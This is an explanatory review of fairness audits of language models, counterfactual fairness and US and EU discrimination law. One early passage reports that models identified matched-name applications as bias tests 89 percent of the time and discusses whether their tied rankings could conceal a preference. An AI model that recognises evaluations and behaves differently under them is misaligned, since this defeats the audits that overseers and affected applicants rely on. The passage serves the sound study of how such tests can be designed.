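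Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the form of the question affects an audit's result. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, about hiring, lending and emergency care. The models rated applicants one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four applicants together. None of 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the data are precise enough to exclude a ranking penalty as large as one reported earlier for charitable aid, but in lending and emergency care they are not. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any demographic difference the researchers measured in the rankings.

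They also found that comparing applications that are identical except for names suggesting different races may be useless. The models always ranked four such applications equal, and when asked an open question about the purpose of the request, they called it a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time. The models also ranked applications equal when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties don't show that they were hiding a preference, only that this test could not have revealed one. Mixing stronger and weaker applications solved the problem, because the models then rarely described the request as a test.

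*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested language models on patients who differed only in race and sex. In the larger of its two studies, covering 17 models, none of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction. Responses varied far more between models and settings than by race or sex. The same White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6 percent of responses under one configuration and 93 percent under another. The opioid results are less reassuring than the pain-rating results, because the smaller study couldn't rule out racial or sex differences of about 20 percentage points.

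*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan in which résumé-search systems favoured White names in 85 percent of comparisons. That figure measures how often White names had an advantage, not how large the advantage was. The paper also cites an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with help from a simulated AI. They followed its racially biased recommendations up to 90 percent of the time, so a person who makes the final decision may not correct a biased model.

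The result of a matched test can also depend on which clue signals race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares clues such as names, dialect and explicit statements. An audit that used only one kind of clue would have given a different direction of bias from the majority of the other kinds in 32.4 percent of comparisons for race and 22.6 percent for gender. The result of a test that uses names may therefore not apply to other signs of race.

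### What a passed test leaves out

A program that isn't given names will pass any test that changes only names. The network without race and gender in the experiments on the Adult data passes tests that change only those attributes for the same reason. But the rest of an application often reveals the applicant's race and gender. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues, a simple statistical model could still predict both quite accurately. Removing the clues also made little difference to how often the language model recommended people from each group.

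Matched applications also test only a tiny part of what the Lipschitz condition requires, because they check only pairs at distance zero that differ in one chosen attribute. Suppose Ana took two years off to care for a parent, while Ben has no gap but slightly weaker references. A name test can't show whether their chances are too far apart, because somebody would first have to decide how much the gap and the references should count.

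### Counterfactual fairness

Changing a name leaves the rest of the application as it was, but a person's race may have affected their schooling, jobs and address as well. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, therefore ask what decision the same person would have received if they had belonged to another group from the start. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

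P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every other group a′. Here A is the person's actual group, X is their recorded features, and Ŷ(a′) is the prediction they would have received in group a′. Background factors U, which the group doesn't affect, stay the same.

One of their examples concerns car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. People of one race also like red cars more, but are no more aggressive. To put numbers on this, let U be a driver's aggressiveness, let A be 1 for that race and 0 for the other, and let a driver's preference for red be

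X = U + 2A.

Ana belongs to the first group and has a score of X = 5. The calculation first infers her aggressiveness from this score, which gives 5 − 2 = 3. It then sets A to 0 and recalculates her preference for red, which falls to 3. The table compares two ways to set her premium.

| Premium | Ana | A driver of the other race with the same X | Ana, had she been of the other race |
|---|---|---|---|
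| $100 × X | $500 | $500 | $300 |
| $100 × (X − 2A) | $300 | $500 | $300 |

The first premium passes a matched-pair test but isn't counterfactually fair, because Ana pays $200 extra for a taste linked to her race. The second fails the test but is counterfactually fair, and it predicts accidents better because it depends only on aggressiveness. The insurer has to know each driver's race to calculate this second premium, so leaving race out of the model would prevent the correction.

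### What data cannot settle about causes

The result depends on the equation for X, and data can't show that such an equation is right for each individual. Suppose half the drivers of each race own red cars. Race may have no effect on anyone's choice. Or it may reverse everyone's choice, so that if they had been of the other race, drivers with red cars would have bought another colour and the rest would have bought red. The records would be the same in both cases, even in an impossible experiment that assigned race at random. Yet a premium based on colour is counterfactually fair in the first case and unfair to everybody in the second.

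Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are generally impossible to disprove and describe causal models as provisional. They offer three ways to build a fair predictor, each with stronger assumptions than the last:

- Use only recorded features that the protected attribute doesn't affect. This requires the fewest assumptions, but there may be no such features.
- Assume hidden factors, such as a student's knowledge, that influence the recorded features in an uncertain way.
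- Assume exact equations, and treat whatever race and sex don't explain as the person's own contribution.

"Counterfactual Fairness" tests its methods on records of 21,790 US law students to predict their first-year grades. The first method uses only inputs that race and sex don't affect, which was impossible here because the researchers believed that both affected all the available scores. The typical error (RMSE) was 0.873 for a model that used everything, 0.929 for one that used an estimate of each student's underlying knowledge, and 0.918 for one that used the part of each score that race and sex didn't explain. The loss of accuracy is small, but the researchers assumed that their own causal model was true when they checked whether ordinary models were fair.

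A designer who can't choose between several causal models can require approximate fairness under all of them. This protects against choosing the wrong model only if the right one is among those considered.

### Can race or sex change while all else stays fixed?

Causal models assume that one cause can be changed while the other mechanisms stay intact, a property called modularity. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) argues that this assumption fails for sex and race, because much of what a model treats as their effects is part of what it means to be a woman or to be Black in a particular society.

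Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments. A causal model separates the direct effect of sex on admission from its indirect effect through choice of department. To measure the direct effect, it changes an applicant's sex and keeps the department fixed. They object that this treats sex as a purely physical trait that causes social patterns, when those patterns help define sex as a social status.

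Matched résumés have the same problem. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) explains that if a tester changes an applicant's race from Black to White but keeps a degree from Howard University, a historically Black university, the degree's social meaning changes.

Some defenders of causal tests reply that the tester changes only what the decision-maker perceives, which is easy to do on paper. Critics answer that perception captures only part of what race is. In another reply, Sen and Wasow compare race to a "bundle of sticks", some of which a tester can change separately. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) describes a third reply, from followers of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who deny that a cause must be something people can manipulate; the moon, for example, causes the tides, though nobody can move it.

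Mossé and colleagues accept much of the objection in their reply. They treat race as a summary of more detailed facts, much as "red" summarizes crimson and scarlet. Turning a red object blue requires changing its exact shade, and changing someone's race likewise requires changing some of the facts that make it up. The causal claim then makes sense, but somebody has to state which facts belong to race and which are separate qualifications.

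This reply saves the method but brings back a judgement that matched pairs seemed to avoid. The tester has to decide whether a Howard degree is part of race, and should change along with the name, or is a qualification, and should stay the same. The tester can't settle this with data, just as they can't use data to settle how far apart two applicants are. The dispute matters less for a test that changes only the name, which can still show that a program responds to names, whatever race is.

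### How the law uses pairs and group statistics

Under US law, an employer who treats someone worse because of race, sex or another protected attribute commits disparate treatment. The Supreme Court explained in 2020 that one test is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes", which is close to the logic of a matched pair. There is another legal test because the Civil Rights Act also forbids employers from letting race or sex be one motive among several.

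In *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) connect this kind of evidence to the definition of individual fairness by arguing that a violation should be provable from a small, fixed number of people and decisions, such as a rejected student and a friend who got in with lower grades. Two people are enough to prove a violation of the Lipschitz condition, whereas a few cases can't prove a difference in rates between large groups. They add that a definition should identify who was mistreated, because a plaintiff has to show harm. The Lipschitz condition doesn't do this, because distance is symmetric and so doesn't show which of the two people was mistreated.

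European Union law also defines direct discrimination by comparison, as treating someone less favourably on a protected ground than another person in a comparable situation. In situation testing, campaigners or officials create the comparison, for instance by sending two couples of different ethnic origin to the same nightclub. France's criminal code has allowed prosecutions based on such tests since 2006.

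Group statistics matter when a neutral rule harms one group more than another, which is called disparate impact in the US and indirect discrimination in the EU. US enforcers have long used a "four-fifths" rule as a warning sign. If an employer selects 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio is 0.6, below the 0.8 threshold. Statistics alone don't decide a case. Knappenberger (2026) explains in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that the employer could traditionally defend the practice by showing a legitimate business purpose, and the plaintiff then had to show that a less discriminatory alternative existed.

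### US and EU rules in late 2026

The US government has turned against disparate impact claims. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the employment guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. In its view, the law should cover only practices that suggest "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". The Education Department withdrew its disparate impact rule in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped bringing such cases, as Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has submitted a proposal for White House review that would withdraw its decades-old guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

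The Civil Rights Act remains in force despite these steps. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of that commission, argues that the Act's disparate impact provisions still protect applicants whom AI systems screen out. Private lawsuits also continue. In June 2026, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss claims that Workday's screening software discriminates against Black applicants, women and older workers. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026) reports that one plaintiff says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs.

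New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, but these audits compare selection rates between groups, not results for matched applications. Gaebler and colleagues note that the law requires no action when an audit finds a disparity and lets employers decide whether it applies to them. Only 19 audits appeared in the law's first six months.

The EU's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk and requires their providers to assess and monitor them. These duties were originally to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. The Act doesn't specify how to measure the similarity between applicants or limit how differently a system may treat two similar people.

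Nguyen and colleagues reported in 2025 that no US statute or regulation had put the technical definition of individual fairness into operation, although they traced the idea to the constitutional guarantees of equal protection and due process. They relied on their earlier review of state and federal law, so the finding doesn't cover laws passed after that review. The US rules described here are consistent with the finding. Disparate treatment law compares individuals only to find out whether a protected attribute affected the decision. The four-fifths rule and New York's audits compare groups. None of these rules would help an applicant who could show only that someone very similar, of the same race and sex, had a much better chance.
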